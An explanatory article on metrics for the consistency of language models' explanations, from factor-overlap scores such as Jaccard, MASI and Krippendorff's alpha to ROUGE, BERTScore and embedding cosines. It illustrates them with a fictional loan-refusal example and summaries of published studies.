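# How the consistency of language models' explanations is measured

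## What does it mean for explanations of one decision to be consistent?

Organisations use language models to judge cases, such as whether a claim is true, which diagnosis fits a patient, or whether a bank should lend to an applicant. The verdict is the model's answer for a case, such as "refuse". The explanation is the text the model generates to justify that verdict. Many papers use the terms "rationale" or "self-explanation" instead. When a user submits the same case again, the verdict often stays the same while the explanation changes. Metrics of explanation consistency measure how far such explanations agree.

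### How one case yields several explanations

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, works through a single step with four candidate tokens. The model gives them raw scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019 by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The software can always take the top candidate (greedy decoding) or draw one at random according to the probabilities (sampling). In this example, sampling picks one of the other three candidates more than a third of the time. The chosen token joins the text and affects how the model scores the next candidates, so drawing "income" instead of "debt" early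 on can change the rest of an explanation.

The software divides every score by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. In the same example, the top candidate's probability rises to 0.869 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 0.453 at 2.0. A higher temperature therefore adds variety to repeat samples, which are several outputs drawn from the same model on the same input.

Setting the temperature to zero, which in practice means greedy decoding, does not remove all the variation. Computers round when they add, so the order of the additions can change the last digits of a token's score, and on servers that process requests in batches, that order depends on the batch size. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that when the top two candidates nearly tie, those digits can change which token is chosen. A model's verdicts can also vary between runs. In a pilot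 for *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro judged which of two replies was better on 50 prompts, ten times each, with identical inputs at temperature zero. It gave the same verdict all ten times on 40 of the prompts, but its verdicts varied on the other 10.

The order of verdict and explanation also matters. A post-hoc explanation follows the verdict, while a chain of thought comes first and becomes part of the text from which the model computes the verdict, so asking for reasons first can change the verdict. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) had models from several providers judge Korean customer-support dialogues against written rules. When the models wrote a rationale before the verdict, agreement between providers rose from 0.55 to 0.64 with the rules in Korean and from 0.71 to 0.78 with the rules in English, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement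 expected by chance.

Suppose, then, that a bank gives a model an applicant's file, which lists income, debts, credit accounts and past payments. Four repeat samples all come back with "refuse". The case is fictional, and so are the four explanations:

- E1: "Debt is high for this income, and there are too few credit accounts."
- E2: "Income is low relative to the debt, and the number of credit accounts is too small."
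- E3: "Debt is high for this income, and there are too many credit accounts."
- E4: "Two payments were missed last year."

E2 rewords E1 and keeps both of its reasons. E3 differs from E1 only in saying "many" instead of "few", but this reverses the second reason, since nobody can have both too few accounts and too many. E4 gives a reason that appears in none of the others but doesn't contradict them, since a person with high debts may well have missed two payments.

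Counting verdicts would miss all of this. Real models show the same pattern. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) found that models agreed on medical answers far more than on the reasons they cited. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), also on medical questions, examines the rationales because only they can still differ when all the sampled answers are the same.

### What can be compared

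Consistency is agreement among explanations, or between an explanation and the model's other outputs. That leaves open which outputs a researcher sets side by side. There are at least five options:

- Repeat samples. The file stays exactly as it is, and the researcher compares E1 with E2, E3 and E4.
- Answers to a reworded input. One version of the file has "owes 40,000" and the other "has debts of 40,000"; the facts are identical.
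- Explanations of related cases. A second applicant has the same debts and accounts but twice the income. The researcher checks whether the model's treatment of the second applicant fits the reasons it gave for refusing the first.
- Explanations from different models. Two models refuse the same applicant, perhaps on different grounds.
- An explanation against the verdict it accompanies. Here one explanation is enough. If the model cites too few credit accounts, the researcher can ask whether the number of accounts had any bearing on the refusal.

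Papers use "consistency" for all of these. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explainable AI, uses the word most narrowly, applying it only to identical inputs and using "continuity" for similar ones. The review does not require explanations from different models to agree, because models can reach the same prediction by different internal routes and an event often has several valid reasons. (E4 raises the same difficulty within a single model.) *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), a study of scientific fact-checking, also repeats identical inputs, but its "verdict consistency" is the share of claims on which three runs give the same verdict, regardless of their explanations.

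In *Robustness in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Mishra (2025) count stable answers to questions that differ only in phrasing as part of consistency. Bolla and colleagues also compare answers across paraphrases, and call this "perturbation stability". When they gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the case of a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect, it kept its diagnosis on two paraphrases and changed it on a third.

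An explanation can also be checked against the model's answers to related questions. In *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that explains why sparrows can fly with "all birds can fly" and then answers "no" when asked whether penguins can fly. Their consistency score is the fraction of follow-up questions on which the model's answer matches what a reader of the explanation would expect. They note in a footnote that an earlier paper calls the same metric "counterfactual simulatability precision". Comparing repeated explanations of the sparrow answer could miss this inconsistency, because the model could repeat "all birds can fly" word for word in every sample and still answer "no" about penguins each time.

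Consistency between models can refer to their explanations or to the answers they reach when given the same explanation. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) measures the similarity of the justifications that several models wrote for their scores of one text. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) give one model's chain of thought to other models and define consistency as how often the answers then match.

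"Self-consistency" also has several meanings. In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* it means agreement between verdicts over three repetitions of a request. In *Self-CTRL* (2026) it means that a model's description of its own behaviour, such as which requests it refuses, matches what it does. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, use it for the fit between an explanation and the answer it accompanies. A review of the field by Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), *Consistency in Language Models*, finds no agreed definition and some that contradict each other. It describes Parcalabescu and Frank's self-consistency as the stability of explanations across similar inputs, but their measure needs only one input and compares how much each part of it contributes to the answer and to the explanation.

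### The three steps of a metric

Most of the metrics follow the same three steps, whatever they compare. The first step is to represent each explanation in a form that a program can handle. This may be the set of cited factors, meaning the features of the case that the explanation names as reasons. It may also be an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. Some metrics keep the sentences as they are and pass them to another model. The second step is to compare two representations with a function that returns a number. The third step, aggregation, applies a rule that combines many comparisons into one score.

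For repeat samples with the mean as the aggregation rule, this gives

C = [2 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ s(r(Eᵢ), r(Eⱼ)), summed over all pairs with i < j,

where n is the number of explanations, r the representation and s the comparison. The fraction in front is one divided by the number of pairs. Four explanations make six pairs, and the ten runs per question that Bolla and colleagues collected make 45.

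The formula also covers the other comparisons if we change what goes into a pair. For a reworded input, each pair contains one explanation from each version. In the penguin example, each pair contains an explanation and one of the model's answers. The explanation is represented by the answer it leads a reader to expect, the comparison is whether the model gives that answer, and the score is the share of pairs that match.

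Papers usually average agreement over pairs of outputs, according to Novikova and colleagues, but some score the whole set at once. Semantic entropy, for example, groups the outputs by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups. The choice of rule can change the score considerably. Suppose three runs give the verdicts "refuse", "refuse" and "approve". One of the three pairs agrees, so the mean over pairs is 0.33. The share of runs that give the most common verdict is 0.67. *Beyond Verdicts* counts a case only when all three runs match, so its rule gives 0.

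An average can also hide differences between kinds of question. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) reports a test in which the language model DeepSeek answered 44 questions about one scientific paper in eight separate runs. The mean similarity between the answers' embeddings was 0.664 across the 28 pairs of runs, where 1 means two embeddings point in the same direction. Similarity was 0.750 for descriptive questions, such as which data a study used, but answers to questions that called for an explanation varied more.

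Sampling settings also affect the score. Novikova and colleagues warn that a high temperature can inflate inconsistency because it makes the model produce tokens it would rarely produce otherwise. A low consistency score at a high temperature may therefore reflect random sampling more than the model itself. Scores from two papers are hard to compare unless both report the temperature.

### Consistency, plausibility and faithfulness

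Consistency is easy to confuse with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to a reader, and with faithfulness, which is how accurately it reports what produced the verdict. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urged researchers to distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, and Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, still define them in much the same way.

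The loan refusal illustrates all three. If the model gives E1 in one run and E2 in the next, its explanations are consistent, whatever the real reason for the refusal. If a loan officer thinks E4 is a sensible reason to refuse, E4 is plausible to that officer. If the model refused because of the applicant's postcode, and would have approved the same file with a different one, E1 is unfaithful, however often the model repeats it and however sensible it sounds.

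Researchers can measure plausibility by asking people to rate explanations. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025), annotators rated 80 explanations on a three-point scale and were told to ignore the model's internal reasoning. Ratings depend on the reader's expertise. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that technical vocabulary may persuade a lay reader while a doctor sees the flaw in the diagnosis.

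Asking people whether an explanation is faithful does not work. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who understood the model well enough to answer would not need the explanation. They worry that a judge could read a convincing explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistake it for the model's actual reasoning. They also want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies and so leaves something out. If debt and postcode both caused the refusal, E1 would be partly faithful.

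Two explanations can contradict each other and still both be faithful. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, call two explanations inconsistent if they give contradictory arguments. In their example, a model answers two questions about the same image, and explains one answer by saying there is a dog and the other by saying there is no dog. They point out that both explanations could be faithful, because the model may detect the dog when it processes the image with the first question but miss it with the second.

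When a model is sampled repeatedly on the same prompt, whether conflicting explanations can both be accurate depends on whether it writes the verdict or the explanation first. If a one-word verdict comes first, every run computes that word from the same text, apart from rounding differences. "Too few credit accounts" and "too many credit accounts" then cannot both be accurate reports of that computation, though E1 and E4 could each report part of it. If the explanation comes first, the runs compute the verdict from different text. The model may then refuse in one run because it has just written "too few", and in another because it has just written "too many".

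## How is agreement on the cited factors scored?

The most direct way to compare two explanations is to list the factors each one cites and count how many they share. Deciding what to list is harder than counting, and small differences in those decisions can halve the score.

### Extracting the factors

A researcher can ask the model to list the factors behind its answer, as Bolla and colleagues did with a prompt that requests three to five "key factors" along with the reasoning and the answer. Alternatively, the model explains its verdict freely and a second language model picks out the factors. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) used this second method on 141,750 explanations of denied requests, such as applications for public housing. The extractor, Qwen3-14B, listed the features that each explanation presented as reasons. A different model repeated the extraction on a sample,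 and its chance-corrected agreement with the original lists was 0.83 to 0.90. Arunkumar V also labelled 200 explanations by hand, and the extractor agreed with those labels at 0.83.

Extraction also adds some noise. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which uses a language model to extract legal issues from court judgments, reports that repeated calls on the same text can return different lists, even at temperature zero with a fixed random seed. This noise lowers a consistency score even though the explanations have not changed. Running the extractor twice on the same explanation gives a rough idea of the size of this effect.

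Researchers can keep the factor names used in the text or map them to a fixed list, such as the fields of the loan file. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) compared 13 prompt formats on two tasks, recommending a financial advisor to a client and rating how risky a prompt is. The model had to give the three factors that influenced it most. Twelve formats let it use its own words, and one made it pick from a list of 18 client fields or eight risk categories. Compared with a prompt that let the model use its own words, the fixed list cut the instability of the ranked factors across repeated queries from 0.929 to 0.235 in the advisor task and from 0.858 to 0.240 in the risk task.

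Some of that drop may come from naming alone, since a model looks unstable if it calls the same factor "savings" in one run and "investible assets" in the next. A fixed list can also omit factors that explanations cite. If "postcode" is not on the list, an explanation that cites it is scored as if it hadn't.

### The Jaccard index

The Jaccard index divides the number of factors that two explanations share by the number that appear in either:

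J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

It is 1 when the two sets are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common. For several repeat samples, we again take the mean over all pairs. (Some papers apply the same index to words. *Same Text, Different Numbers* reports a mean overlap of 0.15 to 0.31 between different models' justifications, but those figures count shared vocabulary and not shared reasons.)

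Suppose we record only the topic of each reason in the four loan explanations. E1, E2 and E3 all become {debt relative to income, number of accounts}, and E4 becomes {missed payments}. Three of the six pairs are now identical, including E1 and E3, even though those two contradict each other. The other three pairs share nothing, so the mean is 3/6 = 0.50.

Recording the direction as well fixes this. "Too few accounts" and "too many accounts" are now separate factors, so E1 and E3 share one factor (high debt for the income) out of three, as do E2 and E3. The mean falls to (1 + 1/3 + 1/3)/6 = 0.28. But the index still doesn't distinguish contradictory factors from merely different ones. Both pairs would also score 1/3 if E3 cited "missed payments" instead of "too many accounts", which wouldn't contradict E1 or E2.

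If the model supplies a weight for each factor, a weighted index can be used, which adds up the smaller of the two runs' weights for each factor and divides by the sum of the larger weights. If one run puts 0.8 on debt and 0.2 on accounts, and another run does the reverse, the unweighted index is 1 and the weighted index is (0.2 + 0.2)/(0.8 + 0.8) = 0.25.

Models seem to disagree more about how much each factor weighs than about which factors matter. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) had several models judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Each model listed its observations, which way each one pointed and how strongly, and then named what decided its verdict. Another language model, checked against two human annotators, matched the observations in pairs of explanations for 2,854 documents. The models largely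 cited the same evidence and read it the same way, but they agreed less often on which piece had decided the verdict, a difference that a plain Jaccard index would not capture.

Researchers who compare human annotators have long scored sets of labels, and they have other formulas for partial agreement. *Auto-Features* (2026), a corpus of car descriptions, uses several of them side by side. Exact match gives 1 for identical sets and 0 for anything else. The Dice coefficient, 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|), gives partial overlap a higher score than the Jaccard index does. MASI, which Rebecca Passonneau introduced in 2006, gives it a lower score by multiplying the Jaccard index by 2/3 if one set contains the other and by 1/3 if they overlap in any other way.

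When direction is counted, E1 and E3 score 0 on exact match, 0.11 on MASI, 0.33 on Jaccard and 0.50 on Dice. Two papers could therefore report very different "overlap" figures for the same pair of explanations. An explanation that cites only the debt scores higher against E1, at 0.33 on MASI and 0.50 on Jaccard, because it leaves out a reason without replacing it with a different one.

### How much overlap chance produces

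Two explanations can share factors by chance. Suppose each cites two factors drawn at random from a list of four. They cite the same pair with probability 1/6, which gives a Jaccard index of 1, and share exactly one factor with probability 4/6, which gives an index of 1/3. The expected index is therefore 1/6 × 1 + 4/6 × 1/3 = 0.39. A list of 20 factors allows 190 pairs, of which one is identical to a given pair and 36 share one factor with it, so the expected index is (1 + 36 × 1/3)/190 = 0.07. A score of 0.39 is thus no better than chance with four factors but far above chance with 20.

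If two explanations each named three factors at random from the 18 client fields that Pawar and colleagues used, their index would average about 0.11. However, the study's risky prompts contain only three or four risks each. Two explanations that each named three of those risks at random would average 0.63 when the prompt contains four risks, and would always score 1 when it contains three.

One solution is to report the chance level next to the score. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models each selected constraints from a list of 200 in 30 separate runs. Across each model's 435 pairs of runs, the mean Jaccard index was 0.405 for GPT-5.5 and 0.072 for Mistral Large 3. Random selection would have given 0.054. The study compared selections rather than explanations, but the same baseline would work for cited factors.

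It is also possible to build the correction into the score. *Stabilizing Sparse Cox Model using Clinical Structures in Electronic Medical Records* (2014) does this for a statistical model that selects predictors from patient records. Its "consistency index" is

(rd − k²) / (k(d − k)),

where r is the number of shared factors, k the size of each set and d the length of the list. If two explanations cite two factors each and share one, the index is 0 with a list of four and 0.44 with a list of 20. The formula needs sets of equal size, so it could not handle E4, which gives one reason where the others give two.

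Krippendorff's alpha has no such restriction. It works for any number of explanations per case and, as *Rating Roulette* (2025) notes in a study of language models that contradict their own ratings, it tolerates missing data. Its formula is

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ.

Here Dₒ is the mean distance between explanations of the same case, and Dₑ is the mean distance between all pairs of explanations in the collection. The distance between two sets can be 1 minus their Jaccard index or 1 minus their MASI score. Alpha is 1 when explanations of the same case always cite the same factors, and about 0 when they are no more alike than explanations of different cases.

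Alpha therefore needs more than one case. With a single applicant, Dₒ and Dₑ are averages over the same pairs, so alpha is 0, or undefined if the explanations are all identical. Suppose we add a second applicant, also with four explanations, and go back to recording only topics. The four explanations of the second refusal all cite the same factors, so the mean distance among them is 0. The mean distance among E1 to E4 is 0.50, so Dₒ is 0.25 and the mean Jaccard index is 0.75.

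Alpha depends on what the second applicant's explanations cite. If they all cite a short employment history, 19 of the 28 possible pairs of explanations have nothing in common, so Dₑ is 19/28 = 0.68 and alpha is 0.63. If they all cite debt and accounts, as E1 to E3 do, only the seven pairs that include E4 have nothing in common, so Dₑ is 7/28 = 0.25 and alpha is 0. In that case, the model has cited debt and accounts in seven of its eight explanations, and explanations of the same applicant agree no more often than pairs drawn from all eight.

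That zero is fair if the model gives a stock explanation for every refusal, but not if both applicants really did have too much debt and too few accounts, since the zero then results from the applicants' similarity. It seems sensible to report the raw mean as well, and to include cases that should have different reasons.

Another decision is whether two explanations agree when both leave a factor out. The Jaccard index ignores joint omissions. Hamming agreement, which is the share of listed factors that both explanations treat alike, counts them. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, give an example in which three annotators look for 31 types of bias in four news sentences. Hamming agreement is 0.91. The annotators never used 20 of the 31 types, and without those it falls to 0.76. (The mean Jaccard index for the same annotations works out at 0.41 with either list.)

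A chance correction based on how often the annotators used each label gives 0.23 with both lists. Two other well-known corrections give 0.90 and 0.83 with the full list, because they assume a different level of chance agreement, so describing a score only as "chance-corrected" is not enough. Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the correction in advance and stating whether the annotators considered every label on the list. Joint omissions are informative on an inspection checklist because somebody has looked at each item, whereas a free-form explanation may leave out the postcode because it was never considered.

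### Two names for one factor, one name for several

The reason given in E1 is high debt relative to income, and the reason given in E2 is low income relative to debt. Both describe the same ratio. A free-text extractor might well label E1 "high debt" and E2 "low income", and a program that compares labels letter by letter would treat these as different reasons. The table shows how the scores change if E3 keeps E1's label.

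| Pair | Topics only | Topics with direction | Direction, two names for the debt factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 and E2 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| E1 and E3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| E2 and E3 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| E4 and any other | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean over six pairs | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.11 |

In the last column, E1 has as much in common with the explanation that contradicts it as with its own paraphrase. If we dropped the direction but kept the two names, E1 would score 1 with the contradiction and only 1/3 with the paraphrase. Inconsistent naming may also partly explain why Bolla and colleagues found so little overlap between runs on medical questions.

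A looser comparison can give credit for similar labels. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) describes an extension of the Jaccard index that does this for correlated variables, and embeddings can do the same for synonyms. But looser matching also raises the score of pairs that should not match. *Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (2026) compared the features that models cited in different medical cases. Matching synonyms with embeddings increased the overlap, but it was still only 0.002 higher between cases in the same clinical category than between cases in different categories.

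Broad names cause the opposite error. Suppose a single entry in the fixed list, "credit history", covers both the number of accounts and missed payments. E1, E2 and E3 become {debt relative to income, credit history}, and E4 becomes {credit history}. E4 now scores 1/2 against each of the others, and the mean rises from 0.50 to 0.75. If "finances" is the only entry, all four explanations are identical and the mean is 1.

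### Matching reasons one to one

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to deal with both kinds of naming problem. Their score, Rationale Consistency, compares a model's reasons with people's, and does not measure whether repeat samples agree with each other. Their matching procedure, MetaJudge, would also work for comparing repeat samples.

The examples come from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which human annotators say which of two replies to a prompt is better and why. There are 250 examples from each of four areas (code, general conversation, multilingual tasks, and science and mathematics). GPT-5 split the annotators' comments into atomic reasons, meaning single, specific points that do not repeat each other, and discarded vague remarks such as "the response is perfectly helpful". Each example has between three and seven reasons, 4.4 on average. The model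 under test then judges the same two replies and lists its own reasons in order of importance, up to a fixed number such as five.

Another language model compares the two lists. It looks at meaning, so different wordings of one point can match, and it gives each match a score between 0 and 1. A criticism that never locates the fault gets 0. Each reason may appear in one match only. From all the pairings this rule allows, the procedure takes the one with the highest total, S. The final score is a soft recall, that is, the share of the human reasons that the model recovered, with partial credit:

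RC = (1/N) × Σ Sₖ/|Hₖ|,

where N is the number of examples and |Hₖ| the number of human reasons in example k.

The loan case shows why the one-to-one rule matters. Suppose E1's two reasons are the reference and another explanation reads "the applicant's finances are weak". Without the rule, that sentence could match both reasons and recover 2/2. The rule limits it to 1/2, and a strict evaluator would give it less because it is vague.

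Wang and colleagues illustrate the metric with a request for advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The annotators preferred reply B and cited four factors: reply A left out the product's name, used hashtags and broke the limit, while B did not mention playing "in advance". Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, also preferred B. The larger o3 cited the missing name, the broken limit and the missing phrase, and scored 3/4. The smaller o3-mini cited B's emoji, clear labels and heading "Under 100 Characters", without counting the characters, and scored 0.

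The same gap appeared over the whole benchmark. Among the 19 models tested, o3 and o3-mini picked the annotators' preferred reply about equally often, but o3-mini's Rationale Consistency was almost 50% lower. The best models reached only about 0.4. How poor that is depends on how many of one annotator's reasons another annotator would also have given. The length of the list matters a little too, because a model allowed only five reasons cannot score above 5/7 when the annotators gave seven.

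Because a language model does the matching, Wang and colleagues had a second one repeat it. The scores from Qwen3 Plus and DeepSeek-R1 were nearly interchangeable, with an R² of 0.983 (1 would mean that one set of scores predicts the other perfectly). The ranking is therefore unlikely to depend on the choice of evaluator, though two evaluators can make the same mistake. This agreement also doesn't settle what a low score means. The reasons o3-mini gave differ from the annotators' and look weaker, but they may still accurately report why it chose B.

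Soft recall doesn't depend on the order of the reasons. For training, the same paper uses average precision, which is higher when the matching reasons are nearer the top of the model's list. Suppose a model lists five reasons, and three of them match a human list of four. Recall is 0.75 regardless of where the matches appear. To calculate average precision, we go to each matching reason and find the fraction of reasons up to and including it that match. We then add these fractions and divide by four, the number of human reasons. If the matches are in places 1 to 3, the score is (1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.75. If they are in places 3 to 5, it is (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5)/4 = 0.36.

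Recall between repeat samples depends on which explanation is the reference. An explanation that cites only the debt has 50% recall when E1 is the reference, but E1 has 100% recall when that explanation is the reference. Averaging the two scores gives one figure per pair. The reference can also be a list of factors from another source, such as a ranking of inputs by SHAP values, which estimate how much each input contributed to an output.

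### What high overlap rewards

Overlap scores favour less informative explanations. A model that cites only the debt in every run scores 1. If another model always cites the debt and adds one further true reason, different each time, every pair of its explanations shares one factor out of three and scores 1/3, although the applicant learns more from them. Generic reasons also raise the score, as broad list entries do, because a reason like "weak finances" fits every file and is easy to repeat. Asking every model for the same number of specific reasons, as Wang and colleagues do, removes some of this advantage.

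A set of factors also leaves out how the factors combine. The explanations "either problem alone would have led to a refusal" and "only the two together led to a refusal" yield the same set, so their overlap is 1. But an applicant who pays off the debt can expect approval only if the second explanation is true.

Arunkumar V gives an example of this from US public housing rules. A family has assets above the limit and owns a home it could live in, and either fact bars it from admission. Gemma-4-12B cited only the assets when explaining the denial. That reason is correct, but a family that brings its assets under the limit and reapplies will be refused again because of the home. The overlap would be perfect if the model gave this explanation in every run, but 0 if it cited only the assets in one run and only the home in another, even though those two explanations together would give the family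 both facts it needs.

Such cases are common when several rules apply at once. The 20 models in the study gave 17,859 explanations of denials that covered at least one true reason in full. In 37% of these explanations, no change to the cited factors would have reversed the decision.

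## What does similarity of wording and meaning capture?

Comparing the full text of two explanations avoids the extraction step and keeps words such as "either" and "only together", which a list of cited factors leaves out. The oldest text-comparison metrics count shared words, and newer ones compare embeddings. Both have trouble with E1 and E3, because a contradiction of a sentence can score as more similar to it than a paraphrase does.

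### Shared words

ROUGE is a family of scores that researchers first used to compare machine-written summaries with human ones. ROUGE-1 counts the words that two texts have in common. Its F1 version, like the Dice coefficient, is twice that number divided by the combined length of the texts. E1 has 13 words and E2 has 16, and they share seven ("debt", "is", "income", "and", "too", "credit" and "accounts"), so they score 14/29 = 0.48. E1 and E3 share 12 of their 13 words and score 0.92.

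ROUGE-L also depends on word order. It uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For E1 and E2, that sequence has only four words (for example "income", "and", "credit", "accounts"), so the score drops to 8/29 = 0.28. E1 and E3 still score 0.92.

Real paraphrases also get low scores on word overlap. *LExT* (Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues, 2025), a framework for scoring explanations of medical answers, gives an example about transplanting kidneys from elderly donors into young recipients. The expert's explanation and the model's both say that survival is about the same as with younger donors but that the kidneys work less well. Their ROUGE-1 score is 0.40 and their ROUGE-L score is 0.33, while their BERTScore, which compares meanings, is 0.89.

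### Words matched by meaning

BERTScore passes both texts through a language model such as BERT, which gives each token an embedding that depends on the words around it. Each token in one text then pairs with the most similar token in the other. If the texts have token embeddings x₁ … xₘ and y₁ … yₖ, then

R = (1/m) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ).

Swapping the texts gives P, and the score is 2PR/(P + R). "Small" in E2 can now match "few" in E1, but so can "many" in E3, because "many" and "few" both describe a quantity and appear in the same place in otherwise identical sentences.

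*Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) measures consistency by collecting ten responses to each of 63 questions and averaging BERTScore over the 45 pairs. Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026) do the same in *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, with three runs on each of 975 questions. Across the seven models they tested, the mean BERTScore between a model's reasoning texts ranged from 0.82 to 0.93, while pairs of runs gave the same answer only 49% to 78% of the time. They conclude that the content of the reasoning is more stable than the answer.

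That conclusion is doubtful because answer agreement can fall to 0, while even unrelated English texts usually get a BERTScore well above 0. The usual correction is (F − b)/(1 − b), where F is the raw score and b is the average score of random sentence pairs, but Şenol and colleagues did not apply it. If b were 0.75, a raw score of 0.86 would become 0.44.

Their most striking case is Llama 3.1 70B on yes/no questions, with a BERTScore of 0.86 but answer agreement of only 0.29. With three yes/no answers, at least one of the three pairs must match, so agreement could not fall below 0.33 if the program could read an answer in every reply. Some of the disagreement must therefore come from failed extraction.

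### One embedding for each explanation

A sentence embedding represents the whole explanation at once. The cosine similarity of two embeddings u and v is u·v/(|u||v|), so for n repeat samples with embeddings e₁ … eₙ the mean over all pairs becomes

C = [2 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ), summed over i < j.

The cosines in the table are assumed values, but their order matches the results of tests on real embedding models.

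| Pair | Relation | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Cosine (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 and E2 | paraphrase | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.85 |
| E1 and E3 | contradiction | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| E2 and E3 | contradiction | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| E4 and any other | different reason | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Mean over six pairs | | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

All three metrics score the contradictory pair, E1 and E3, higher than the paraphrases, E1 and E2. This also distorts the mean, which serves as the consistency score. Without E4, the three remaining cosines average 0.87. If we replaced E3 with another paraphrase of E1, with a cosine of 0.85 to both E1 and E2, the mean would fall to 0.85 even though the model no longer contradicted itself.

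BERTScore does little to avoid this problem. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) computed BERTScore and the cosine similarity between embeddings for explanations of what individual features in a model represent, and found that the two measures agreed closely.

### Negation, antonyms and numbers

*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine embedding models gave the negation a higher similarity score than the paraphrase, and the ninth scored the two equally. One model gave the paraphrase 0.82 and the negation 0.94.

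Over a larger set of sentence pairs, the results depended on how close the paraphrase was. The models scored the paraphrase above the negation in 77% of cases when people had rated it as nearly equivalent to the original, but scored the negation higher in 52% of cases when people had rated the paraphrase as only roughly equivalent. Explanations that keep the main point but change some details are probably only roughly equivalent.

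Cao also used a harder test that combines negation with antonyms, as in "not small" for "large". The models had to pick the true paraphrase from three candidates. Eight general-purpose models were right 59% of the time on average, compared with 33% for guessing. A larger model built on a language model reached 82%.

Reversals of meaning are harder to detect in long sentences. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) takes a sentence of about 45 words on scholarship funding and inserts "very well" after "may". The cosine similarity between the two versions is 0.96, and negating one of them raises it to 0.98.

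Part of the reason, as Frias (2026) points out in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, is that people usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two but replace most of the words when they restate it. In Frias's test sentences, the reversals had a word-level Jaccard index of 0.72 with the original, compared with 0.06 for the full restatements. Across nine embedding configurations and 20 original sentences, the reversal moved the embedding less than the restatement in all 180 comparisons.

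When Frias compared pairs with equal word overlap, the pattern disappeared, and reversals moved the embedding further than paraphrases in 29 of 36 comparisons. With the two best configurations, a randomly chosen paraphrase scored above a randomly chosen reversal 79% to 90% of the time. These percentages are rough because the test had only 80 pairs and one annotator. Still, they suggest that some embeddings reflect a reversal, but that differences in wording usually have a larger effect. The same would happen with the loan explanations, since E1 shares 12 of 14 distinct words with E3 (0.86) and 7 of 20 with E2 (0.35).

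Retraining the embedding model can help. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) fine-tunes embedding models on examples of negation and hedging generated by a language model. Cao leaves the model unchanged and gives more weight to the embedding dimensions that separate negations from paraphrases. With 200 training examples, this raised the average antonym test score from 59% to 74%. Another option is to replace the embedding with a model trained to recognise entailment and contradiction.

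Embedding models struggle even more with numbers. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 questions, such as which stocks have a price-to-earnings ratio above 200. Each came with two answers that differed only in the number, such as 220 and 180. The correct answer's embedding should have been closer to the question's. Across 13 embedding models and 18 number formats, it was closer 54% of the time on average, where chance is 50%.

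Deng and colleagues found that embeddings differed less when numbers appeared in a sentence than when they stood alone. When they raised the size of a shareholder's holding by one in a sentence, the cosine similarity between the two versions' embeddings stayed close to 1. An explanation that changes only "debt of 40,000" to "debt of 90,000" may therefore look almost unchanged by this measure.

### Why the score needs a baseline

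A mean cosine of 0.69 is hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated explanations would score. Most of Cao's models gave cosines between 0.2 and 0.8 for pairs of sentences that people had rated as barely related or on different topics, and one family of models gave 0.6 to 1. Shailya and colleagues found that a blank text had a cosine of 0.31 with an expert's explanation. A garbled passage that mentioned software lessons scored 0.88 against an explanation of pain relief for rib fractures.

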